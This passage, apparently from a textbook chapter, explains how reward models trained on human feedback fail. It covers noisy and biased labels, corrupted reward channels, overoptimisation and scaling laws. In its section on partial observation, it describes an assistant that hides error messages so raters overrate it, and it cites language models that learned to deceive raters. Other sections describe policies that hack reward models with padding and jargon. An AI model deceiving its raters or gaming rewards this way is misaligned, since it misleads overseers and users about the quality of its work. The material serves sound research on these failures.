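Cheng and colleagues focused on the mistaken rater because earlier work had found it especially harmful. They also tested RIME with the last three raters, and it had the highest average score on all four tasks they tried. They acknowledge that real people's errors may differ from all of these simulated errors and call for more realistic simulations.

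The percentage of corrupted labels is hard to interpret without knowing how they were corrupted. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on seven-level comparisons, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and learned from the data how large a reward gap each level represents. When they replaced half of the labels with random levels, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 75.7% on the RewardBench test and from 65.4% to 62.9% on RM-Bench.

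Replacing half the labels with random levels is much milder than flipping half of them, which would have left nothing to learn. A random level points the right way three times in seven and is a tie once in seven, so only about 21% of all labels ended up pointing the wrong way. Moving every label up or down by one level did no measurable harm (84.6% on RewardBench), because this can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

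The effect of errors also depends on which labels are wrong. In one test, Bukharin and colleagues flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest difference in reward, where a mistake is most misleading. With a quarter of the labels flipped this way, the four-legged robot reached only 21% of the reference return under the ordinary loss and 26% with R3M.

Real raters who share a bias can produce errors like these. Suppose raters prefer the dawdling walk in 70% of the labels. If the designer assumes a flip rate of 0.2, the correction raises that share to 83% and makes the error worse. RIME, R3M and Hölder-DPO can also make it worse, because a reward model that has learned the majority's preference will assign low probability to the other 30% of labels. The methods would then reduce the influence of these correct labels, discard them or even reverse them.

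## Correcting systematic errors

Suppose a designer compares two policies on a task. Policy A succeeds 60% of the time and policy B 50%. The judge, a person or another model, marks 20% of successes as failures and 10% of failures as successes. A's average score is then $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.52$, and B's is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$. Both scores are below the true success rates, but A still scores higher than B.

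Now suppose B's failures look convincing, and the judge passes 30% of them. B's score rises to $0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55$, and B wins. Collecting more labels makes this mistake more likely. B comes out ahead about 64% of the time with 100 verdicts on each policy, 91% with 1,000, and practically 100% with 10,000.

The correction for a yes/no judge doesn't help if it uses the same error rates for both policies. Using A's rates (0.1 and 0.2) for both gives estimated success rates of 60% for A and 64% for B. Any other shared pair of rates also leaves B ahead, because the formula subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number. With B's own false-positive rate of 0.3, the estimate for B is $(0.55 - 0.3)/(1 - 0.3 - 0.2) = 0.5$, which is correct. To correct a bias, the designer therefore has to know how the errors depend on the behaviour.

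### Reward or bias?

The labels alone can't provide this knowledge. Write a person's average score for behaviour $x$ as

$$f(x) = r(x) + b(x),$$

where $r$ is what the person really wants and $b$ is the bias. For any function $c$, the reward $r + c$ and the bias $b - c$ add up to exactly the same scores. Suppose the robot's owner gives the direct walk a 5 and the dawdling walk a 7. Perhaps the owner values careful walking and has no bias. Or perhaps the walks are worth 6.2 and 3.1 to the owner, and a weakness for careful-looking movement shifts the scores by −1.2 and +3.9. Unlimited data would determine $f$ precisely and still leave both explanations open.

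Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to infer their preferences, even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The argument extends to raters, because giving a score is also behaviour.

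Some absurd explanations fit any behaviour and are very short:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner is just a list of what they do.
- The person wants exactly what they do. Each action they take has a reward of 1, every other action has 0, and the planner picks the highest.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

Any explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each of the absurd explanations adds only a line or two of code to that description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a realistic explanation takes more code because it also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies.

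Their result about opposites has a short proof. Negating the reward function and having the planner reverse the sign leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest, but they would first need to know which explanation is realistic.

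Ordinary reward modelling comes close to assuming that people want exactly what they do, because it treats every consistent pattern in the labels as something the person wants and only inconsistency as error. Avoiding this requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a belief about what people want or how they go wrong that can't be learned from observation alone. They point out that people constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

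One way to correct systematic errors is to assume a specific model of them. For example, researchers have inferred people's preferences together with a particular bias, such as short-sighted planning. This works only if people have that bias. Lindner and El-Assady (*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, 2022) observe that most methods assume no bias, and that attempts to learn biases from data have had mixed results. They think a realistic model would have to vary with the person and the situation, and change over time.

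Collecting several types of feedback can also help expose systematic errors. If the owner praises the robot for dawdling but drives it straight to the charger when given a remote control, at least one of the two signals is misleading. The designer still has to decide which to trust, and a bias that affects both will go unnoticed.

The most direct solution is to use a set of trusted labels. Where the designer knows $r(x)$, subtracting it from the score gives the bias. To correct other scores with this bias, the designer has to assume that it is about the same for similar behaviour.

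### The corrupted reward channel

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove that learning from a faulty reward depends heavily on such assumptions. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent observes a reward that may be wrong, and the error can differ from state to state. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

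If every reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, no agent can be sure of doing well. Any world has a mirror image in which each state's true reward is 1 minus the original and the corruption is changed so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true returns in the two worlds over $t$ steps add up to $t$. If it earns 80 points in 100 steps in one world, it earns 20 in the other. Any policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. For example, a robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the corrupt one.

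Knowing that corruption is rare doesn't necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues also considered an agent that knows only a few states are corrupt, can move around freely, and has many high-reward states available. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and tries to maximise the true reward, not the observed one. With $n$ states that might be corrupt, its average regret per step can still be as high as $1 - 1/n$, or 0.9 out of a possible 1 when $n$ is ten. This is because the agent explores and then settles in the state that seems best, and in some possible world that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward.

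The underlying problem is that the agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state. A shower that breaks the sensor also breaks the only evidence about showers. Everitt and colleagues' way out is *decoupled feedback*, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward from somewhere else. For example, a person could carefully evaluate a recording of the robot in the shower after the robot has left. Suppose that at most $q$ states corrupt the reports the agent receives there. The agent can then learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time, provided that for every state at least one of these conditions holds:

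- The agent can observe the state's reward from a place that is known to be safe.
- The agent can observe it from more than $2q$ places.

If $q = 2$, five places are enough, because at most two reports are wrong and the other three outvote them.

Everitt and colleagues also suggest having the agent pick at random among states with high observed rewards. If it picks from 100 such states and at most 5 are corrupt, it will land in a corrupt state at most 5% of the time, whereas an agent that always seeks the highest observed reward may spend all its time in one.

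The majority rule suits faulty sensors because a sensor's errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the report, and reports received in most places are probably correct. Everitt and colleagues note that a supervisor with irrational habits needs a different analysis. Asking five people doesn't correct an error that all five share, such as the same wrong idea about dawdling.

### When raters see only part of what happened

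Raters with no bias of their own can still make the same mistake if they share the same incomplete view. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a rater sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the behaviour with the higher expected return under that belief. A reward model fitted to these preferences learns how good the behaviour looks to the rater.

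Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, a failed one −5, and an untouched system 0. The assistant succeeds one time in four, and the user sees a message when it does. If the log is blank, the user thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that nothing happened, so the user values a blank log at −0.5 on average.

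| Policy | True return | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system alone | 0 | −0.5 |
| Install and show errors | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| Install and hide errors | −2.25 | 1.1 |

The best policy is to leave the system alone, but training on the user's preferences favours installing and hiding the errors. With these numbers, a more suspicious user wouldn't solve the problem, because leaving the system alone also produces a blank log, and suspicion would make that policy look worse too.

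Lang and colleagues prove that such a policy must fail in at least one of two ways. With *deceptive inflation*, the policy makes the rater overestimate it more than an optimal policy would. With *overjustification*, it gives up some real value to make a better impression, as when an assistant clutters its output with long logs to show how much it has done.

Suppose training produces a policy that looks at least as good as the truly best one but is actually worse. The gap between how good it looks and how good it is must then be larger than the same gap for the best policy. That gap equals the rater's average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the rater must overestimate the learned policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which language models learned to deceive raters who had limited time or an incomplete view.

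If the designer knows what raters believe when they see a blank log, the reward model can account for those beliefs. In proof-of-concept experiments, this improved the resulting policies. But the designer can infer only the average value of the possibilities behind a blank log from the rater's preferences. An average of −0.5 fits values of 0 for an untouched system and −5 for a hidden failure, but it also fits 1 and −14. The designer could narrow this down by assuming that hidden failures are as bad as visible ones, though a hidden failure may well be worse because nobody fixes it. Lang and colleagues show that in some tasks the remaining ambiguity disappears, while in others it allows arbitrarily high regret. It is usually better to show raters the full log, if they have time to read it.

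### Comparing scores within five seconds

Some biases, such as a live trainer's shifting standards, are easier to remove because they change slowly. If the shift changes all scores at a given moment by the same amount, subtracting one score from another given seconds later removes almost all of it.

*Pref-GUIDE* uses this idea to improve an earlier method called GUIDE, which trains agents in two phases. While a person watches, the agent learns from their continuous scores, from −1 to 1, added to the game's sparse rewards for finishing. Meanwhile, GUIDE collects the scores and fits a reward model to them by regression. After the person leaves, the reward model supplies the scores. Pref-GUIDE keeps the first phase but fits the reward model differently:

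1. Take ten consecutive clips with their scores, which cover five seconds.
2. Compare every clip in the window with every other, which gives 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score wins.
3. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the feedback range, call the pair a tie. On the full scale from −1 to 1, that is a difference of less than 0.1.
4. Fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to all the pairs from that person.

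A second version adds voting. It fits a separate reward model for each person, then uses every model to rate the clips that the other people scored. The average vote, after rescaling, becomes the label for a new reward model. If 35 of 50 models rate the first clip higher, the label is roughly 0.7, so the new model also learns from the level of agreement.

The data came from 50 people who had each trained agents in three visual games, spending five minutes on Bowling and ten minutes each on Find Treasure and one-on-one Hide and Seek. After the people stopped, the agents trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other games. The researchers reported results for all 50 people and for the 15 with the highest scores on cognitive tests, who had given better guidance in the original GUIDE study.

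The single-rater version of Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three games with the top 15 participants, but fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure with all 50. The researchers attribute this to biased and noisy feedback from some participants. Reusing the scores may have made the problem worse, because one careless score affects nine of the 45 comparisons in a window.

The voting version did best in every game, both with all 50 raters and with only the top 15. In Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, it also beat agents trained with detailed, expert-designed rewards based on distances and explored area. Its results were about as good with the full group as with the top 15, so voting seems to have cancelled out much of the noise from weaker raters.

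In further tests with the top 15, removing either the five-second windows or the tie margin made the single-rater version worse. Averaging the votes also worked better than taking a simple majority. In Bowling, training one reward model on everyone's comparisons worked better than voting, but it did worse in the other two games, where the researchers suspect that conflicting labels did more damage.

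These results are strong evidence that local comparisons and voting help with feedback from real people. Such evidence is rare in this literature. The method used the same window length and tie margin for all 50 people, and the researchers suggest that a short warm-up could fit both to each person.

### Biases that voting keeps

It helps to split each rater's error into a part that everyone shares and a part of their own:

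$$f_i(x) = r(x) + b(x) + e_i(x).$$

Here $e_i(x)$ is the personal error of rater $i$. If these errors are independent and have mean zero across people, averaging over more raters shrinks their effect but leaves the shared bias $b(x)$ unchanged.

Suppose each of 51 raters independently has a 60% chance of preferring the better clip. The majority is then right about 93% of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 7% of the time.

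Voting can remove personal quirks and lapses of attention. It also removes differences in how harshly people score if each person's scores are converted to comparisons first. It does not remove preferences that most raters share, such as for long answers or a confident tone, or mistakes that come from watching the same misleading video. If most raters like flattery, a larger panel will prefer it more reliably (OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025). Comparing two behaviours within a five-second window has a similar limit, because it cancels shifts in the rater's standard but not a liking for one of the behaviours.

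Voting can also discard preferences that aren't errors. If 70% of people want a robot to walk fast and 30% want it to walk gently, voting ignores the minority. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces PREC, a method that learns a small number of reward models instead of one. PREC uses clips that users have labelled good or bad. It alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best explains their labels and refitting each model, mainly to the labels of its own users. Other users' labels keep a small weight so that a model with few users doesn't overfit.

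In simulated walking tasks with sparse and noisy labels, policies trained with PREC did better than a single shared policy on three measures of social welfare. They also outperformed separate policies for each user, because individual users had too few labels. However, PREC groups people only by how they label, so it can't distinguish a group with unusual preferences from one with an unusual bias.

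### Calibrating with a few clean labels

Experts who take longer, or who can run the program being judged, can supply reference labels that reveal a shared bias. In the opening example, B wins whenever the judge passes more than 24% of B's failures. If the judge actually passes 30% of them, experts would need to identify a little over 200 of B's failures to show with reasonable confidence that the rate exceeds 24%. If there are only two policies to compare, letting the experts choose between them would be simpler. Calibration is worthwhile when a reward model has to score thousands of answers that no expert will see.

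*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects good/bad labels using error rates specific to each answer $x$. The rate at which a good answer is labelled bad is $\mu(x)$, and the rate at which a bad answer is labelled good is $\nu(x)$. The corrected label comes from the formula for a yes/no judge, with these rates in place of the shared error rates.

The hard part is to estimate the rates, since most answers have only one label. CleanRM trains a small network to predict them as follows:

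1. Predict $\mu(x)$ and $\nu(x)$ for each answer and compute its corrected label.
2. Match the answers that have corrected labels to answers that have clean labels, at the lowest total cost. Matching two answers costs more if their content or their labels differ. The total is a Wasserstein distance, the measure that STEADY uses to keep its piles of scores apart.
3. Adjust the network to reduce this cost, and repeat.

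The corrected labels have to agree with the clean labels on similar answers. A reward model then trains on the noisy labels with a corrected loss that uses the estimated error rates. If those rates are right and always add up to less than 1, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels on average.

In the experiments, the researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, with probabilities that depended on the answer. They measured how much of the variation in clean test labels each reward model explained ($R^2$). A negative $R^2$ means the model predicted the labels less accurately than always guessing their average would have.

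| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrected loss, one error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| TrainRef, best of 20 other methods | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Letting the rates vary made a large difference, especially on HelpSteer. However, several of the other methods had a lower mean absolute error than CleanRM on each dataset. The researchers also used the reward models to train language models. On HarmBench, a safety test, Qwen3-8B scored 0.67 without correction, 0.75 with TrainRef and 0.79 with CleanRM.

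The test favoured calibration because the clean labels were correct by construction and covered the same kinds of answers as the noisy ones. In practice, experts make mistakes, and error rates can change as a policy improves, as Sumyk and Kosovan warned about their computer-use agents. The designer should therefore keep adding clean labels on the current policy's behaviour, especially behaviour with the highest predicted rewards.

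### Users who choose when to respond

Companies often collect feedback from users instead of paid raters, by recording when someone clicks, copies or upvotes an answer. This is cheap, but users decide when to respond. Suppose 1,000 people read mathematical answers and 1,000 read small talk. If 20% respond to the mathematics and 2% to the small talk, the reward model gets 200 labels for mathematics and 20 for small talk, and mostly learns what makes a good mathematical answer.

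*CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, corrects for users responding to some answers more often than others. It weights each label by 1 divided by its *propensity score*, the probability that a user responds to that answer. Suppose users label 200 of 1,000 mathematical answers and 20 of 1,000 small-talk answers. The mathematical labels then each count 5 times and the small-talk labels 50 times, so both groups have a total weight of 1,000. CausalRM also adjusts its loss for mistaken labels. The researchers report improvements of 32.7% on HarmBench and 49.2% on WildGuardMix, both safety benchmarks.

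Reweighting by type of answer doesn't help when users' choice to vote depends on what they thought of that particular answer. Suppose 900 readers are satisfied with an answer and 100 are annoyed by it. If 5% of the satisfied readers vote and half of the annoyed ones do, the answer gets 45 upvotes and 50 downvotes, even though 90% of its readers liked it. The right weights would be 20 for each upvote and 2 for each downvote, but the designer can't calculate them without knowing how often satisfied and annoyed readers vote.

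Copying is harder still to interpret, because there is no button for disapproval. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also in the habit of copying that kind of answer. If $p$ is the probability that the user likes the answer and $t$ is the probability that they would copy one they liked, then after no copy the probability that they liked it is

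$$\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt} .$$

Suppose a user likes a response with probability $p$, and gives positive feedback on a response they like with probability $t$. With $p = 0.8$ and $t = 0.9$, as might be the case for factual answers, there is a 29% chance that the user liked a response they gave no feedback on, so silence is a bad sign. With $t = 0.05$, as in casual conversation, the chance is 79%, so silence is almost no evidence either way. ImplicitRM trains one network to estimate $p$ and another to estimate $t$, and uses these probabilities in place of the missing labels.

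The paper proves that the resulting loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. But the data show only how often people copy an answer, which is $p \times t$. A copying rate of 40% could mean that 80% of people like the answer and half of those copy it, or that half like it and 80% of those copy it. This is again the problem of separating reward from bias, and ImplicitRM can solve it only if some further assumption, perhaps one built into the networks, is right. Its tests used simulated copying, so they don't show how well the method separates the two for real users.

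*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends targeted interventions to overcome the limits of unprompted feedback. For example, a company could ask a small random sample of users for a verdict on the latest answer they received. If nearly all reply, the company can estimate $p$ directly from their verdicts, then compare that estimate with the copying rate to get $t$.

### Combining human feedback with environment reward

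In some tasks, the designer also has an environment reward that captures part of what people want. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes several ways to use it together with human feedback. TAMER+RL combines the environment reward with the human reward that TAMER learns. In DQN-TAMER, a later version, one agent learns from human feedback and another from the environment reward, and the final policy is a weighted average of their policies. How best to combine the two rewards was still an open question when the survey appeared.

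The simplest combination is a weighted sum,

$$R(s,a) = R_{\text{env}}(s,a) + \beta\, \hat r(s,a),$$

where $\beta$ sets the influence of the human feedback. Recall the generous owner whose scores let the robot earn half a point per round trip by stepping back and forth. The environment reward takes off 1 point per step, or 2 per round trip. Before discounting, the round trip is then worth $0.5\beta - 2$, which is negative as long as $\beta$ is below 4. With $\beta = 1$, the robot loses 1.5 points per round trip and does better by walking to the charger.

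A designer can also start with a large $\beta$ and reduce it over time, so that human feedback speeds up early learning without permanently biasing the policy. This makes sense if the environment reward is more reliable than the feedback. In the corridor, though, the environment reward has no penalty for hitting the cat, and the owner's scores may be the only sign that hitting it is bad. If $\beta$ falls to zero, the robot has no reason to keep avoiding the cat.

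## How a reward model goes wrong although it fits the labels

Suppose the robot's owner now labels every pair of walks correctly, and the reward model fits every label. The robot can still learn something the owner would hate, because the labels constrain the reward only for behaviour that appears in the clips. Training pushes the robot toward whatever the model scores highest, even if no clip shows it.

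### Behaviour that nobody compared

Imagine the corridor has a side passage of ten squares, and no clip shows the robot there. The reward model's loss depends only on the clips, so any rewards for those ten squares fit the labels equally well. A neural network assigns them rewards by extrapolating from the squares it trained on. An extrapolated reward that is too low does little harm because the robot stays away, but if it is too high, the robot goes there. Suppose each square independently has a 10% chance of a reward high enough to draw the robot away from the charger. The chance that at least one square does is 65%, or over 99% with fifty such squares.

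*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this failure in Reacher, a simulated arm that has to move its fingertip to a target. The researchers recorded 324 attempts by a trained policy with different amounts of random action mixed in. A program compared every pair of recordings by environment reward, which gave 52,326 labels without errors. The fitted reward model ranked 96.6% of new pairs correctly, but a policy trained on it folded the arm and spun it very fast.

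In the recordings, fast movement coincided with high reward slightly more often than not, so the model had learned a small bonus for speed. The spinning arm moved far faster than anything in the recordings, and at those speeds the small bonus became a large one. The model gave the spinning policy a return of 45.0 but gave a policy trained on the environment reward a return of only 3.4. The learning algorithm had therefore worked, and the error was in the learned reward. The same model correctly ranked an arm that only folded up below one that reached the target.

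### Features that accompany good behaviour

A reward model can also go wrong by rewarding something that usually comes with success. In another of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's meant better feeding. The model learned to reward a low signed difference instead of a short distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the model gave its highest rewards for moving the spoon toward the back of the patient's head.

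| Task | Model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the model | Success after training on environment reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Tien and colleagues call it *reward misidentification* when a learned reward has a low test error but optimising it produces poor behaviour. Testing on new pairs doesn't reveal the problem, because they come from the same source as the training pairs and contain the same coincidences. When label noise was added using the Bradley–Terry formula, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong and test accuracy stayed just as high, but the resulting policies did far worse. On the feeding task's training data, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the environment reward than the one learned from clean labels, but it was further away on the states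 that the trained policies visited.

Removing irrelevant inputs helped a great deal in Reacher but not in feeding, where the misleading input (the spoon's position relative to the mouth) is one that the reward model needs. Removing too many inputs can also cause failure. When the model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. A policy trained on the environment reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same restricted view, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

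Agents can make a similar mistake even when they train on the correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training and agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin.

For language models, the best-known feature that tends to accompany quality is length. Long answers often contain more information, so even accurate labels will often favour them. Users are also biased toward long answers, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes, which strengthens the association. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The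 model picked the better answer only 33.6% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

A policy can exploit such features quickly. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on a proxy reward for legal questions gave answers that were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose during training, while accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points.

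### Why high scores overstate quality

Even a reward model with no blind spots and no misleading features will overrate the behaviour that a policy settles on. Write the model's score as $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the true quality of an answer and $Z$ is a random error. An answer can get a high score by being good or by having a lucky error, and the answers with the highest scores usually have some of both. If $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, then the expected quality of an answer with score $\hat x$ is

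$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x \,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)} .$$

When quality and error have equal variances, on average half of a high score is error. If both variances are 1 and the designer picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, that answer's score averages 2.5 and its quality 1.25. With 1,000 answers, the averages rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between score and quality grows with the number of candidates because a larger pool tends to contain larger positive errors.

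Under these assumptions, quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Quality falls as the score rises only if something else goes wrong, such as a reward for padding that continues long after padding stops being useful.

### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of a policy's answers changes as the policy is optimised harder against a reward model. Human judges would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced them with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, the *gold reward model*. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers fitted much smaller reward models to these labels, optimised GPT-3 policies against the small models, and scored the results with the gold model.

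They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the starting policy writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks one. To compare different amounts of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

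which is zero if the policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ favours answers that $\pi_0$ rarely gives. Their measure of distance is $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The gold reward, counted from the starting policy's average, closely followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ have different values in the two formulas. In each, $a$ determines the early improvement and $b$ how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

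As an invented example, take best-of-n with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$. The gain is $d - 0.1d^2$, which peaks at $d = 5$ with a value of 2.5 and returns to zero at $d = 10$. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so each distance corresponds to a number of answers:

| Answers sampled | Distance | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
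| about 200 billion | 5 | 2.50 |
| about $7 \times 10^{43}$ | 10 | 0 |

With these values, nobody could sample enough answers to reach the peak, but with a worse reward model they could. If $b$ is 0.25, the peak moves to $d = 2$, or about 150 answers, and the gain falls to zero at $d = 4$. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

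Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so they tolerated more optimisation. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Reinforcement learning covered far more distance than best-of-n for the same increase in the small model's score, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

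The gold model's preferences are correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Overoptimisation could start earlier with real labellers because of this gap.

### What newer experiments have changed

Direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the reference and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted direct alignment methods well. Correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of several features the policies exploited.

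Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of the answers suit any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, no policy can improve on the starting one by more than

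$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}} .$$

The second term comes from counting the answers that the labels cover. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the labels contain no information about any other answer. The best of $N$ independent normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, so better selection can't add more than that. In practice, the divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. If $p$ is fairly large, going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm and raises the limit by only about 40%.

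In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs. The highest gold reward reached with each small reward model closely followed this square-root-of-logarithm curve, even when 33.6% of the labels contradicted the gold model's ranking. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The researchers only selected among answers from a fixed policy, so they have not tested the rule on policies that change during training.

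*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models that judge which of two stories is better. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. On stories written by people, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. But in seven of eight settings, the same gold judge rated new policies trained with the verdict-only judges higher than those trained with the reasoning judges. Training a reasoning judge for longer could also lead to a worse policy. A version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

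These results also complicate Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same distance. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked after about 130 training steps, a medium one after about 320, and the two smallest after about 460, near the end of the run. A more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses sooner.

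The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain. The gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may have shared preferences with the other verdict-only judges. When a different model compared the best policies' stories, it chose those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to settle the ranking. A high gold score also didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line.

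### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

The usual defence is to subtract $\beta \times \mathrm{KL}$ from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, and it did not raise the gold reward at any given KL distance. Choosing $\beta$ is also difficult. In one of Raychev and colleagues' tests, the weakest penalty gave the highest gold reward, so a cautious setting would have lost most of the improvement. Adding a penalty of this kind made the results worse in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks.

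*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose that under the starting policy the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A new policy copies the starting policy almost all the time, but gives answers with errors above $t$ with probability $10/t$.

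- For $t = 1{,}000$, it gives such answers 1% of the time. This adds at least 10 to the average predicted reward, at a divergence of about 0.08.
- For $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it gives them once in 100,000 answers. The predicted reward again rises by at least 10, and the divergence is only about 0.00015.

The policy can therefore reach arbitrarily high predicted reward with almost no penalty, while its typical answer is no better than before. This doesn't happen with normally distributed errors, because extreme errors are so rare under the starting policy that favouring them requires more and more divergence from it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

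They examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for inputs that one of the models would overrate. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its answers would have gained roughly 0.02 in reward at a divergence of about 13. These results are reassuring about extreme errors, but the independence assumption is doubtful. A model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the answer's content, and a policy can exploit those errors even if none are extreme. Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure but not this one.

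### Several reward models at once

A designer can also train several reward models on the same labels and average their scores. This helps to the extent that their errors differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that such ensembles beat single reward models. Ensembles of models that were pretrained separately did better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning. Some kinds of reward hacking persisted in every ensemble because all the members made the same mistakes.

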